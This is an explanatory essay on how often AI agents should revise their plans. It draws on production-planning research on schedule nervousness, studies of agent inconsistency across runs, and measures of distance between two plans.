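# How often AI agents should change their plans, and how much change people can follow

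## Why a change of plan costs the people who rely on it

Replanning means making a new plan, or revising the current one, after work on the plan has begun or its maker has shared it. Factories replan when a machine breaks down or a customer brings a delivery date forward. Software agents built on language models now do it too, and a rewrite needs little beyond computing time. It is harder on the people who approved the old plan, built their own work around it or set aside hours for it. Deciding how often an agent should change its plans therefore means considering how much change those people can follow, as much as how good the plans are. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, transport and other organised work, has dealt with a version of this problem for about fifty years.

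### Plans and schedules

*Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, by Smith, Frank and Jónsson, describes planning as working out a course of action to achieve an objective. The course of action can include branches, loops and parallel steps, though in practice most planning programs produce a simple sequence, or an ordering in which only some steps must precede others. A scheduler starts from a known list of tasks and decides their times, their order and the resources each will use, such as people or machines. A planner usually cannot tell at the outset how many tasks the goal will take, because each choice leads to others. The paper gives the example of a spacecraft that has time for only some of the observations it could make. Choosing an observation means also choosing an instrument, which must then be calibrated against a target. Turning towards a target can take up to thirty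 minutes, which leaves less time for everything else.

A small correction to one step can grow into a different plan, partly because changing an early choice may force changes to the later choices that depended on it.

Project managers distinguish a plan from a schedule in much the same way. GAO's *Planning, Scheduling, and the Scheduler*, a guide from the US government's audit office, describes the schedule as a model of the project plan that calculates the dates of its activities, and both planning and scheduling as work that continues throughout the project. Revising a plan is therefore not a sign of failure in itself, since people learn details as they go and a good plan takes account of them.

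Revising a schedule is disruptive because people act on it before it changes. According to Leus and Herroelen's *A branch-and-bound algorithm for stable scheduling in single-machine production systems*, factory managers use an advance schedule to book key staff and equipment, order materials, time machine maintenance, make agreements with suppliers and subcontractors, and promise deliveries to customers. Other people's commitments then depend on the schedule, and the planner may have no record of them.

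Starting early can also do harm. In Leus and Herroelen's model, no job may start before its announced time, because the parts and tools may not be there yet. Their suppliers took the announced start as the due date. The same rule applies to timetables for trains, flights, university courses and sports fixtures. For most passengers, a train that leaves four minutes early is a worse surprise than one that leaves four minutes late.

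### How an agent comes to hold a plan

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to follow written instructions. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls such a model and connects it to tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The agent turns the model's output into an action and includes the result in the next call. For longer tasks, it needs a record of the remaining work, which is its plan.

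The simplest kind of plan is a written list of steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. If a user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the system writes one step for a browsing agent to find the papers and another for a coding agent to build the file. It can also assign steps to the user, whom it treats as a member of the team. Program code would have allowed more elaborate plans, but the designers chose ordinary sentences because users have to read and edit them.

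AgentScope, a framework for building agents, keeps a plan file alongside a shorter to-do list, typically of five to eight items. Every update replaces the whole list, so ticking off one item and rewriting all of them are the same operation. A person who wants to know which happened must compare the old list with the new one.

AI agents, like people, can lose track of a shared plan. When many agents work together, the plan becomes a queue of tasks and a set of assignments. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents running a model from Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers told one lead agent to split the problem into parts and assign them to 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database, and kept plans in a common file repository. In early attempts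 at a previous version of the project, agents lost track of its state and stopped collaborating effectively until the developers moved them to a platform that showed which pieces were ready for work.

Calendar changes affect other people the most. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), ChatGPT can read, schedule and update events in Apple's iCloud Calendar, and can send email from an iCloud account. A calendar entry often includes several people, and editing it changes the plan for all of them.

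Agents of this kind are no longer used only by programmers. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then they had required a $100 subscription. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI measures its models on chores such as booking classes and ordering groceries. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also has access to emails, logins and calendar events, as Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a reporter describes agents that triage email and make hair appointments. Runs have also grown long. The Fermat team worked for 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it. When an agent books a haircut or a class, its plan takes up part of the day of a hairdresser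 or teacher who never installed an agent.

### The clock, the event and the rolling horizon

Agents usually replan either at fixed times, whether or not anything has happened, or in response to news, such as a cancelled flight or a reply to an email. Commercial products offer both. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, a scheduled task in ChatGPT can run once, repeat at set times, start when an event occurs or monitor for changes. OpenAI's examples include checking dashboards every morning and updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email.

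The event can also be the agent discovering that it is stuck. Magentic-UI's lead agent reviews progress in every round of work. If it finds that the plan no longer works, the system stops work, drafts another plan and asks the user to approve the new one.

Scheduled revisions come when people expect them, but urgent news has to wait for the next one. If an agent instead revises its plan in response to events, people learn of changes promptly, but the changes can come at any hour, and there can be several in one bad morning.

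Operations research has a standard procedure for replanning at fixed intervals, called the rolling horizon. *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules*, in *Management Science*, describes how planners solve the problem for several periods ahead, carry out only the first period's decisions, then update the model one period later and repeat. Suppose a workshop plans four weeks ahead and replans every Monday. Each week's work appears in four successive plans, first as week four and finally as week one, so the plan for that week can change three times before the workshop carries it out. With a horizon of *H* periods, it can change *H* − 1 times.

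The planner still has good reason to look far ahead. The article's main result, for a model with quadratic costs, is that cost performance improves steadily as the horizon lengthens. But each extra week in the plan is another week that the planner may revise after people have read it, and the basic procedure includes no penalty for doing so. A supplier who needs a fortnight to deliver uses the plan mainly for weeks two to four, which the planner treats as provisional. The new plan can also differ sharply from the last one when very little has changed, a tendency that production engineers call schedule nervousness.

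Churn is how much a plan changes over time. It depends on both the number of revisions and the size of each. One revision that moves ten appointments may produce the same churn as ten revisions that move one appointment each, but the ten revisions make people check their calendars ten times.

### Who has to redo what

The approver is the person whose consent started the plan. In Magentic-UI, no work begins until the user accepts the plan by pressing a button or typing a word. Mozannar and colleagues argue that this early effort reduces later work, because a user who has already cleared up ambiguities and corrected the plan should have less to fix and can watch the agent less closely. A revision undoes some of that benefit. The approver has to find what changed, work out whether the reasons for the first consent still hold, and decide again, quite possibly in the middle of something else.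 Magentic-UI also lets one user run many tasks at once, and its designers regard people's ability to oversee all those agents as the main limiting factor.

Developers can reduce the approver's work by letting the agent act without asking for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode that blocks edits until a person approves a plan, and an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Sessions on several Anthropic subscriptions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Training material from Anthropic combines the two modes, so that an engineer approves a plan and the agent then applies each change without a further prompt. The same material recommends tracking how often the finished code still matches the plan file. This is sensible because approving one plan does not mean approving the plan that replaces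 it, and an engineer who gets no prompt may still believe the agent is following the approved plan.

A colleague who depends on the plan may never have seen it, but their work starts when one of its steps ends. For example, an agent may be due to finish a draft on Thursday, and a designer may have kept Friday free to lay it out. If the agent moves the draft to Monday to include better figures, the designer has nothing to do on Friday and too much to do on Monday, and must warn the printer. Changing the draft's content can be worse than delaying it, because any pages the designer has already laid out to the old outline are wasted.

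Leus and Herroelen assign a cost to each unit of time by which a job starts late, to represent disruption inside the workshop and late delivery to customers. In a small invented example with six jobs of one time unit each, the best schedule with no idle time had an expected cost of 4.08. Allowing nine units instead of six left three spare to absorb overruns, and the expected cost fell to 1.005. A planner who cared only about the earliest planned finish would have left out the spare time, and the workshop and its customers would have had to deal with more disruption.

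The scheduled person is the one whose time the plan allocates, such as a nurse on a rota, a courier or someone invited to a meeting. When a shift moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, the nurse has to look for childcare and a colleague to swap with. Some losses cannot be recovered. If an agent cancels a ten o'clock haircut at nine, the hairdresser cannot get back the customer who wanted that slot and went elsewhere.

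Current permission controls do little for people who rely on an agent's plan but didn't delegate the work. OpenAI lets the person who delegates work to a workplace agent require it to ask them before it sends an email or adds a calendar event. The agent doesn't ask the people who will receive the email or find the event in their calendars.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. For example, a Magentic-UI user who approves a plan may also find that it includes a step only they can do.

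### When a better plan leaves people worse off

An agent normally revises its plan because the new one scores better on some measure, such as an earlier finish or a lower price. Call that gain *g*, and call the work that everyone else must redo *r*, measured in the same unit. The group benefits only if *g* is greater than *r*. An agent that considers only *g* will accept every revision with a positive gain, even when *r* is larger.

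Suppose an agent moves a meeting to save its user twenty minutes of travel, and eight colleagues each spend five minutes rearranging their day. Together the colleagues lose forty minutes, twice what the user saved. The agent may have reasoned correctly, because the measure it was improving did not count the colleagues' time.

It is not obvious how an agent could count what other people lose when it changes a plan. A calendar shows an appointment but not the invitation someone declined to keep it, and a supplier's own arrangements are in files the agent cannot open. Refusing to revise also harms people who depend on a plan that has stopped working, usually later and with less warning. Factories that reschedule too rarely, for example, let delays accumulate. The difficulty is deciding how large a gain justifies the work a revision makes for others, and how many such revisions they can take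 in.

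## Schedule nervousness: small changes in, large changes out

Production engineers began writing about schedule nervousness in the 1970s, after factories had handed much of their planning to computers. The software was material requirements planning (MRP), which turns a sales forecast into dated orders for every part. Joseph Orlicky, an engineer at IBM, worked out its principles in 1964 and published the first book about it in 1975.

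MRP starts from the master schedule, a list of the products a factory intends to finish and the dates for each. The software looks up each product's components, subtracts any already in stock and counts back from the due date by the time each component takes to make or buy. Gershwin's (2006) slides for an MIT course show how it repeats the calculation for each component's own components, and so on down. Suppose a customer wants a product in week 4, and the product contains two copies of an assembly that takes two weeks to build. The factory must start two assemblies in week 2. If each assembly contains three valves, it also needs six valves that week. Gershwin lists change notices among the software's standard outputs, along with the orders themselves.

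Steele's article on the "nervous" MRP system appeared in the same year as Orlicky's book. Greenwood's MIT thesis, *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System* (2001), quotes Steele's definition of nervousness as "excessive changes to low-level requirements" without a major change to the master schedule. Low-level requirements are the orders for parts, which may be several steps below the product a customer buys. Two years after Steele's article, Mather published *Reschedule the Reschedules You Just Rescheduled*, which attributed the problem mostly to the formulas factories used to choose order sizes, and little to customers changing their minds.

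Slow computers hid some of the problem. According to *World Class Master Scheduling*, a handbook for production planners, early MRP calculations took hours, so factories ran them at weekends. Managers also believed that running them more often would cause needless changes in the shop. Customers kept changing their orders during the week, but nobody told the shop, so its schedule looked stable.

### How ten extra units cut today's order by two thirds

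Every production run or delivery has a fixed cost, such as preparing a machine or sending a lorry, which favours a few large orders. But large orders leave stock in the warehouse, which also costs money. Lot sizing means choosing how much to order at a time, given these two costs.

Suppose a setup costs 100 and holding one unit for one period costs 1. Customers will want 50 units in the first period, 60 in the second and 35 in the third. Ordering all 145 units now costs 230: 100 for the setup, 60 to hold the second period's units for one period and 70 to hold the third period's units for two. Ordering 50 now and 95 next period costs 235, so the single order is cheaper.

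Now the forecast for the third period rises by 10 units, to 45. A single order would cost 250, while ordering 50 units today and 105 next period would cost 245. A planner who takes the cheapest plan therefore cuts today's order by about two thirds, from 145 units to 50, to save 2%.

| Third-period demand | Cost of one order now | Cost of ordering 50 now and the rest next period | Cheapest order today |
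|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 230 | 235 | 145 |
| 40 | 240 | 240 | 150 or 50 |
| 45 | 250 | 245 | 50 |

If third-period demand is *x*, one order costs 160 + 2*x* and two orders cost 200 + *x*. The costs are equal when *x* is 40. As *x* passes 40, the lowest cost rises gradually, but the order that achieves it drops by 100 units. Near that point, keeping the old plan would add almost nothing to the cost. If the forecast went from 39 to 41 and back to 39 before the order went out, a planner who always chose the cheapest plan would cut the order by 99 units and then restore it, saving 1 each time.

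A small change in the inputs can cause a large change in the schedule when two very different plans cost almost the same. A method that always finds the cheapest plan is particularly prone to this, because it switches plans for any saving, however small. The Wagner–Whitin method finds the cheapest set of orders, yet few factories adopted it. Carlson, Jucker and Kropp, in *Less Nervous MRP Systems* (1979), say that people often explained this by the method's extreme sensitivity to estimates of future demand. Their version adds a penalty for changing the schedule, which raises costs only slightly because the old plan is usually nearly as good as the new one.

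### From one product to its parts and suppliers

A change to one order grows as it passes down through the components. In one of Greenwood's examples, a customer takes two units of a product every week. The product contains an assembly that the factory makes in batches of five. That assembly contains a smaller one, which the factory makes in batches of 12, and each smaller assembly uses one purchased part. The customer then moves one unit, half a week's demand, from week 5 to week 4. The factory runs out of the larger assembly a week early and has to start another batch of five. That batch uses up the smaller assemblies, so an order for 12 purchased parts, six weeks' demand, also moves from week 5 to week 4, and the supplier has to deliver a week sooner.

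Suppliers who rush one customer's order may delay another's, so the disruption can reach firms that have nothing to do with the original product.

*Revisiting Rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2017) reproduces the forecasts that a real company gave its supplier. In week 1 the company expected to order 2,160 units for week 3. In week 2 it raised the figure to 5,940, and in week 3 it ordered 5,400. Its forecast for week 8 went from zero to 7,020 in a single revision. Li and Disney compare this with the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more at each step away from the final customer. The bullwhip effect concerns the orders a firm places, whereas nervousness concerns the orders it says it will place. A retailer whose orders varied widely, but always as announced, would cause the bullwhip effect without causing nervousness.

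Li and Disney modelled a retailer that orders enough each period to bring its stock up to a target, which it adjusts as its sales forecast changes. In their numerical example, 100 unexpected sales make the retailer order 156 more units than planned, 100 to replace what it sold and 56 because high sales now suggest high sales in the next two periods. They measure nervousness by the errors in the retailer's forecasts of its orders, and in this example it is about twice the variance of customer demand. They found that nervousness exceeded the variance of demand in most cases where high demand tends to follow high demand.

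When the retailer corrected only part of its stock shortfall each period, nervousness in the example fell from 2.44 to 0.72. Total costs for the retailer and manufacturer fell from about 110 to 106, although the retailer spent more on stock. The model ignores capacity limits and assumes known delivery times, so real savings could be quite different.

### What one aerospace company measured

Greenwood's thesis includes measurements from Hamilton Sundstrand, which makes aircraft components. In 2000, its suppliers delivered more and more parts late, and they blamed about half of the problem on the company's schedules. The company's MRP software ran for eight hours every Sunday, and suppliers received a new schedule on Monday. Sometimes the new schedule included parts that were already overdue but had not been in the previous week's requirements.

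The company first looked at what its own staff were doing. Planners traced the surprises to scrapped or lost parts, spares orders and changes to work on the shop floor. Managers retrained staff and let fewer people alter work orders, but saw no noticeable improvement. Staff were mostly making small changes for good reasons, and the software made many more changes each weekend than they made during the week.

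Greenwood suspected the rules that combined several weeks' needs into one order. For example, a factory needs 100 parts in week 5, 225 in week 8 and 195 in week 10. The software combines needs over seven weeks, so the supplier sees one order for 520 parts in week 5. Then the factory scraps five parts and needs replacements at once. This starts a new seven-week period immediately, and the supplier now sees 105 parts due this week and 420 in week 8. It ships the 75 it has in stock and disrupts its other work to make the remaining 30. But the factory doesn't need those 30 yet, because the 75 will last until week 5, and the next schedule shows nothing due before then.

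To measure the effect, Greenwood compared 15 consecutive weekly schedules for 2,020 randomly selected parts. The company had one schedule for internal use, which was close to its actual needs, and another for suppliers, in which the software combined orders for the cheaper parts into lots of up to 17 weeks' demand.

| | Internal schedule | Suppliers' schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per part per week | 0.76 | 0.46 |
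| Average size of a change, in weeks of demand | 6 | 21 |

Combining orders hid many small changes and made the remaining ones much larger. Multiplying the two rows gives a rough churn of 4.6 weeks of demand per part per week in the internal schedule and 9.7 in the suppliers' schedule. Suppliers therefore had fewer revisions but about twice the churn.

A few parts with enormous changes account for much of the 21-week average. For half the parts, the average change was six weeks of demand or less, and excluding the 10% of parts with the largest changes lowers the average to seven weeks. Greenwood was also unsure of the normal demand for many parts, but that error cancels out when the two schedules are compared for the same part. Changes in the suppliers' schedule were about the same size as internal ones for parts in weekly lots, three to four times as large for eight-week lots, and about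 five times as large for 17-week lots. This steady increase is good evidence that lot size caused the larger changes, at least at this company.

### News, longer horizons, noise and ties

Some revisions follow new events, such as a cancelled order or a broken machine. The plan has to account for these events, but it may change more than they warrant, as it did after the five parts were scrapped.

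Plans can also change because the planner sees further ahead. In the lot-sizing example, a planner who knew only the first two periods' demand, 50 and 60, would order 110 units today. Adding a third period with demand of 35 raises the order to 145. Adding a fourth with demand of 40 brings it back to 110, because a second order in period 3 can now cover periods 3 and 4. Under a rolling horizon, each revision adds a new period to the plan, so orders not yet placed can change this way even if every forecast is right. For this reason, *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* (Blackburn, Kropp and Millen, 1986) studies nervousness from lot sizes and the planning horizon separately from nervousness due to uncertain demand.

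Forecasts can also change and then partly change back. The company in Li and Disney's example raised its forecast for week 4 from 4,860 to 7,020, then reversed half the increase a week later. A supplier who receives the first revision can't tell how much of it is noise. How much noise contributes to nervousness overall is less clear. In a simulation, Ho and Ireland (*Correlating MRP system nervousness with forecast errors*, 1998) found that forecast errors did not necessarily make schedules less stable, and that a suitable lot-sizing rule could cope with them.

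*Analytical Planning Stability Research* (Inderfurth, 2024) reviews mathematical results for simpler systems with one product. One common rule orders a fixed lot, or several, whenever stock runs low. Its stability score falls when a revision adds or removes planned orders. More variable demand lowered the score at every lot size, and the score was lowest when a lot covered between one and two periods' demand. At the worst lot size, the rule scored 87% under fairly steady demand and 57% under very variable demand. Ordering at fixed intervals scored 100% because revisions changed only the order quantities. These results agree with Ho and Ireland's that the ordering rule largely determines how much uncertainty disrupts the plan.

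Sometimes a program makes an unforced change to a plan, meaning that nothing relevant to the task has changed. If third-period demand is exactly 40, one order and two orders both cost 240, and the choice may depend on which plan the program examines first. Installing a new version of the program or sorting its inputs differently could then change the plan.

### When a language model writes the plan

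Language-model agents also have to respond to news, and their plans can change as later steps become clearer. But they make unforced changes far more readily than MRP, which nearly always produces the same orders from the same inputs. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text and usually picks one partly at random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how an agent's repeated calls to the model can amplify a small difference in one output. For instance, a slightly different search query may return different results, which affect everything the agent does next.

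Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable text, but agents still behave differently from run to run. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two sets of first attempts by the same model, at temperature zero, on 980 web-programming tasks. On 113 of the tasks (11.5%), one attempt passed and the other failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of variation to technical details such as arithmetic rounding and the number of requests a server is handling at once.

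Whether an agent passes or fails a task is weak evidence about its plan. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recorded the steps of six models, running each ten times on 19 office tasks such as finding a free slot in a calendar. The simulated calendar and other tools always gave the same answer to the same query, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for the details they entered. Runs were more consistent on scheduling tasks, at 0.91 and 0.77.

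Yagubyan considers differences in detail harmless because they did not predict whether a run succeeded. They may be harmless to the user who set the task. But the scoring checked for things such as the right recipient and date, and two runs could pass that kind of check while scheduling a meeting for different hours, which the people invited would notice.

Some of the variation probably arises because many plans would satisfy a vague request about equally well. Agreement on details fell to 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Clearer instructions help, but *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents may still behave inconsistently on well-specified tasks, and suggests that they follow different plans on different runs. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models five times on each task and found that smaller models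 were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to reach a solution. Models tended to choose similar kinds of action but vary the order, which would affect a colleague waiting for one step to finish.

Rewording a request is the nearest equivalent to forecast noise, because it changes the input but not the task. Rabanser and colleagues tried five rewordings of each task, and many models became less successful, though the newest generally did a little better. Renaming or reordering the data from the models' tools had little effect on most of them. The researchers compared success rates, so their results are only indirect evidence that rewording changes plans.

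Agents also tend to make more mistakes when their actions vary more. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Harder questions account for some of the gap, and for the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, no relationship remained once Mehta controlled for difficulty.

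Better agents might therefore vary less in ways that matter. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place clinical orders and found that when an agent passed a task on every run, its orders differed only in their labels, if at all. But recent work still finds inconsistent results. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026), published in October, had models write planning programs five times for each of 15 tasks. One model, Astra, had the same success rate every time on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but its results on mazes had a standard deviation of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers' own method showed no variation on 14 of the 15 tasks, so much of this inconsistency is avoidable. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), from November, found that in a working business system, substantially more queries succeeded at least once than succeeded every time.

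Most of these experiments started each run from scratch. An agent revising a plan can usually see the old one and copy much of it, so its revisions may vary less. The results apply more directly to full replanning, where the agent solves the updated problem without trying to keep the old plan. If an agent did this every morning from an unchanged request, Yagubyan's score for scheduling tasks suggests that about a quarter of the details would differ from the day before. Some differences would be trivial, such as the format of a date, but others could be changes to times people had already planned around.

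## Measuring how far two plans differ

Greenwood could add up the changes in an aerospace company's schedules because each change was a number of parts in a given week. Most plans have no such common unit, since a single revision may drop one step, delay another and swap the order of two more. A plan distance is a number that measures how much two plans differ. Researchers calculate it in several ways, and two of these can rank the same pair of revisions in opposite orders.

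### Six tasks and a closed room

Suppose six one-hour tasks share a room that is never available at noon. Before work begins, the building manager announces that the room will also be closed from 10:00 to 11:00, so task 2 has to move. Plan X moves it to the end of the day and leaves the other tasks where they are. Plan Y keeps the tasks in order and pushes tasks 2 to 6 back to the next free slots.

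| Task | Owner | Old start | Start in plan X | Start in plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| 2 | Ben | 10:00 | 16:00 | 11:00 |
| 3 | Ana | 11:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 |
| 4 | Cy | 13:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |
| 5 | Ben | 14:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| 6 | Cy | 15:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 |

Both plans finish at 17:00. Plan X affects only Ben, but it moves one of his tasks by six hours. Plan Y moves tasks for all three people, mostly by an hour.

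### Steps, hours and order

An influential measure in research on automated planning comes from Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*. It counts the steps that appear only in the old plan and adds those that appear only in the new one. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write it as

*D*(*π*, *π*′) = |*π* \ *π*′| + |*π*′ \ *π*|

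Here *π* is the old plan, *π*′ is the new one, and *π* \ *π*′ is what remains of the old plan after removing the steps it shares with the new one. Repeated steps count separately, so if the old plan includes two identical calls to a supplier and the new plan includes one, the distance is 1. The order of the steps does not affect the distance.

The distance depends on what counts as a step. If a step is "Ben's task at 10:00", plan X removes one step and adds one, for a distance of 2, and plan Y has a distance of 10. If a step is just "task 2", all the plans contain the same six steps, so both distances are zero.

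Schedulers often add up the changes in start times instead. If task *i* moves from *s*ᵢ to *s*ᵢ′, the total shift is Σ|*s*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ|, which is six hours for both plans. Both plans give up the 10:00 slot and use the 16:00 slot, so their start times add up to six hours more than before. Any plan that uses the same slots and moves no task earlier also has a total shift of six hours, so this measure cannot distinguish between such plans.

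Some delays matter more than others, so Leus and Herroelen multiply each job's delay by a weight, *c*ᵢ, that can vary from job to job. They compare planned start times with the average actual ones, but the same weights can be used to compare two plans by calculating Σ*c*ᵢ|*s*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ|. In their six-job example, each hour of delay counts as 4 for two important jobs and 1 for the others. If Cy's tasks were the important ones here, plan X would score 6 and plan Y 12. If Ben's were, plan X would score 24 and plan Y would still score 12.

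Order matters when one task uses the result of another. A simple measure is the number of pairs of tasks whose order is reversed between the old plan and the new one. Six tasks make 15 pairs. Plan X reverses four of them, because task 2 now follows tasks 3, 4, 5 and 6, while Plan Y reverses none.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, measure order differently. They find the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both plans, even if other steps come in between. They then count the old steps missing from that series (*m*) and the extra steps in the new plan (*e*), and divide by the combined length of the two plans:

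*D* = (*m* + *e*) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Reversing a two-step plan gives a distance of 0.5, while Fox and colleagues' count gives zero. In plan X, five tasks keep their order and task 2 counts once as missing and once as extra, so the distance is 2/12, or about 0.17. The distance would be the same if task 2 had moved past only one other task, but the number of reversed pairs rises with every task it passes.

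### Near dates and promises

A change to this afternoon's work gives people less time to respond than a change to next month's. The difference is important under a rolling horizon. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1988), in *Measuring Master Production Schedule Stability Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, examined how to measure stability in that setting. One way to give near periods more weight is to multiply each change by a factor that shrinks with time:

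*D* = Σ *α*^(*t* − 1) |*Q*ₜ′ − *Q*ₜ|

*Q*ₜ and *Q*ₜ′ are the old and new orders for period *t*, and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.5, changing this week's order by 100 units adds 100 to the distance, while the same change to an order four weeks later adds about 6.

The same idea breaks the tie over the room. Suppose an hour's shift counts as 1 for task 1, 0.5 for task 2, 0.25 for task 3 and so on. Plan X then scores 3 and plan Y about 1.2, because plan X shifts a task that was about to start by all six hours. When a task moves earlier, its weight should depend on the new time, since that is when someone first has to act.

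A cruder version compares only the first few steps. The first three tasks were originally 1, 2, 3. In plan X they are 1, 3, 4, which takes two edits, and in plan Y they are unchanged.

Factories also have to decide what counts as a change to an order. Inderfurth distinguishes between a change in the order's size and a change in whether there is an order at all, and between looking at the next period and looking at several. Each score is divided by the largest possible change to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete stability. The type of change measured affects what a manager would conclude. With fixed lots, for example, the lot size affects how often next period's order appears or disappears, but not how stable its quantity is. A haulier deciding whether to send a lorry would care about whether there is an order, while a supplier deciding how many parts to make would also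 care about the quantity.

None of these measures directly shows whether the agent has kept its promises. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) treats a promise as a condition that the plan should bring about, such as a package reaching the person who will wrap it, and assigns a penalty to each broken promise. The share of commitments preserved is the number of promises kept divided by the number made, with more important promises weighted more heavily if necessary.

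If every start time is a promise, plan X preserves five of the six and plan Y preserves one. But perhaps nobody minds exactly when Ben works, and Cy only needs the result of task 2 by 13:00. Then the only promise is that deadline, which plan Y meets and plan X misses.

| Measure | Plan X | Plan Y | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed plus steps added, including times | 2 | 10 | X |
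| Total shift in start times | 6 hours | 6 hours | Tie |
| Total shift, with more weight on early tasks | 3 | 1.2 | Y |
| Pairs of tasks in reverse order | 4 | 0 | Y |
| Edits to the order of the first three tasks | 2 | 0 | Y |
| Start times kept | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | X |
| People affected | 1 | 3 | X |

Talamadupula and colleagues choose the measure according to why the plan should stay stable. They count only the removed steps if the agent just has to warn others about what it has dropped, and count the added steps too if it has to explain the whole revision to a supervisor. Neither count can safely replace checking whether the new plan keeps the agent's commitments. In their simulated warehouse, the method that preserved the most steps generally broke the most commitments. It changed some steps that other agents relied on, and some of the steps it kept no longer had the same result.

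Checking commitments requires a list of them, which an agent may not have. In *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) instead measure how much the new plan's use of resources, such as vehicles, differs from the old plan's, since other agents may have planned around the old plan's bookings.

### Where the measures go wrong

Some changes replace a step with an equivalent one. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, object that under Fox and colleagues' count, sending a different truck along the same road is as large a change as sending a boat. Both remove one step and add one. They prefer normalized compression distance, which uses a file-compression program. If two plans are similar, a file containing both compresses to little more than the size of one. With *C* as the compressed size, the usual formula is

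NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Changing one character in the truck's number leaves most of the text the same, so the distance is small, but Babli and colleagues designed their measure to detect that kind of swap. The change harms nobody if the second truck was idle, but it cancels a colleague's delivery if they needed that truck that afternoon. Whether a substitute is equivalent depends on who else was using it, which the text of the plan doesn't show.

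A plan's wording can also change while every action stays the same, as when "Email Priya the draft on Thursday" becomes "On Thursday, send Priya the draft". Any comparison of the text, including compression distance, will register a change. A count of changed steps will be zero only if both sentences are first translated into the same action, with the same recipient, document and day. A program can do this, but it will sometimes get it wrong, so testers should check a sample by hand. Even a correct zero understates the work for an approver, who has to read the new wording to find out that the actions are the same.

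Conversely, an agent can change what it does without changing its written plan, which is harder to spot. For example, the plan may include the step "book a hotel near the venue". The agent books one hotel on Monday, then restarts and switches to another on Tuesday. Any measure that compares only the written plans gives a distance of zero, but a colleague who booked the first hotel to be near the others is now alone there. To detect the change, testers need to compare the agent's actions or their results. Patrón and Birch include results in their measure. They list the facts that could be true when the plan ends and count those that differ between the two plans. By default, they give this difference the same weight as the difference in steps.

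Changing a step that nobody knew about may not affect anyone. If an agent planned to search one database before another and then swaps them, the distance is positive even though nobody else has to adjust. Talamadupula and colleagues say that commitments arise partly from publishing a plan, because other agents then base their own plans on it. This suggests giving unpublished steps a weight of zero, with some exceptions. The agent may have already spent resources setting up part of the plan, which they also count as a source of commitments. People can also rely on a step without being told about it, as when a colleague sees a free hour in a shared calendar and books it.

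### Churn and unforced changes

Churn builds up over a series of plans. If the agent produces plans *π*₀, *π*₁ and so on up to *π*ₙ, churn is the sum of the distances between each plan and the next:

*C* = *D*(*π*₀, *π*₁) + *D*(*π*₁, *π*₂) + … + *D*(*π*ₙ₋₁, *π*ₙ)

Suppose an agent moves a meeting from 15:00 to 16:00, then moves it back later that day. The first and last plans are identical, but the churn is two hours. Rodriguez and Novas point out in *From MRP Nervousness to Shop Floor Schedule Nervousness* that researchers usually count changes between consecutive planning periods and ignore those within a period. Anyone who compared the agent's calendar only once a night would miss both moves.

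Ordinary progress can also look like churn. When an agent finishes step 1, step 2 becomes the first step of the remaining plan, so testers should remove finished steps from the old plan before comparing it with the new one. With a rolling horizon, they should compare only the periods that both plans cover.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, uses "plan churn" more narrowly, for a fault in robots that keep rewriting the start of their route for negligible improvement. Howard detects it from two signs:

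- The robot replans many times within a sliding window, such as the last minute.
- Each new plan makes large edits to the first steps. The size of an edit is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the plan.

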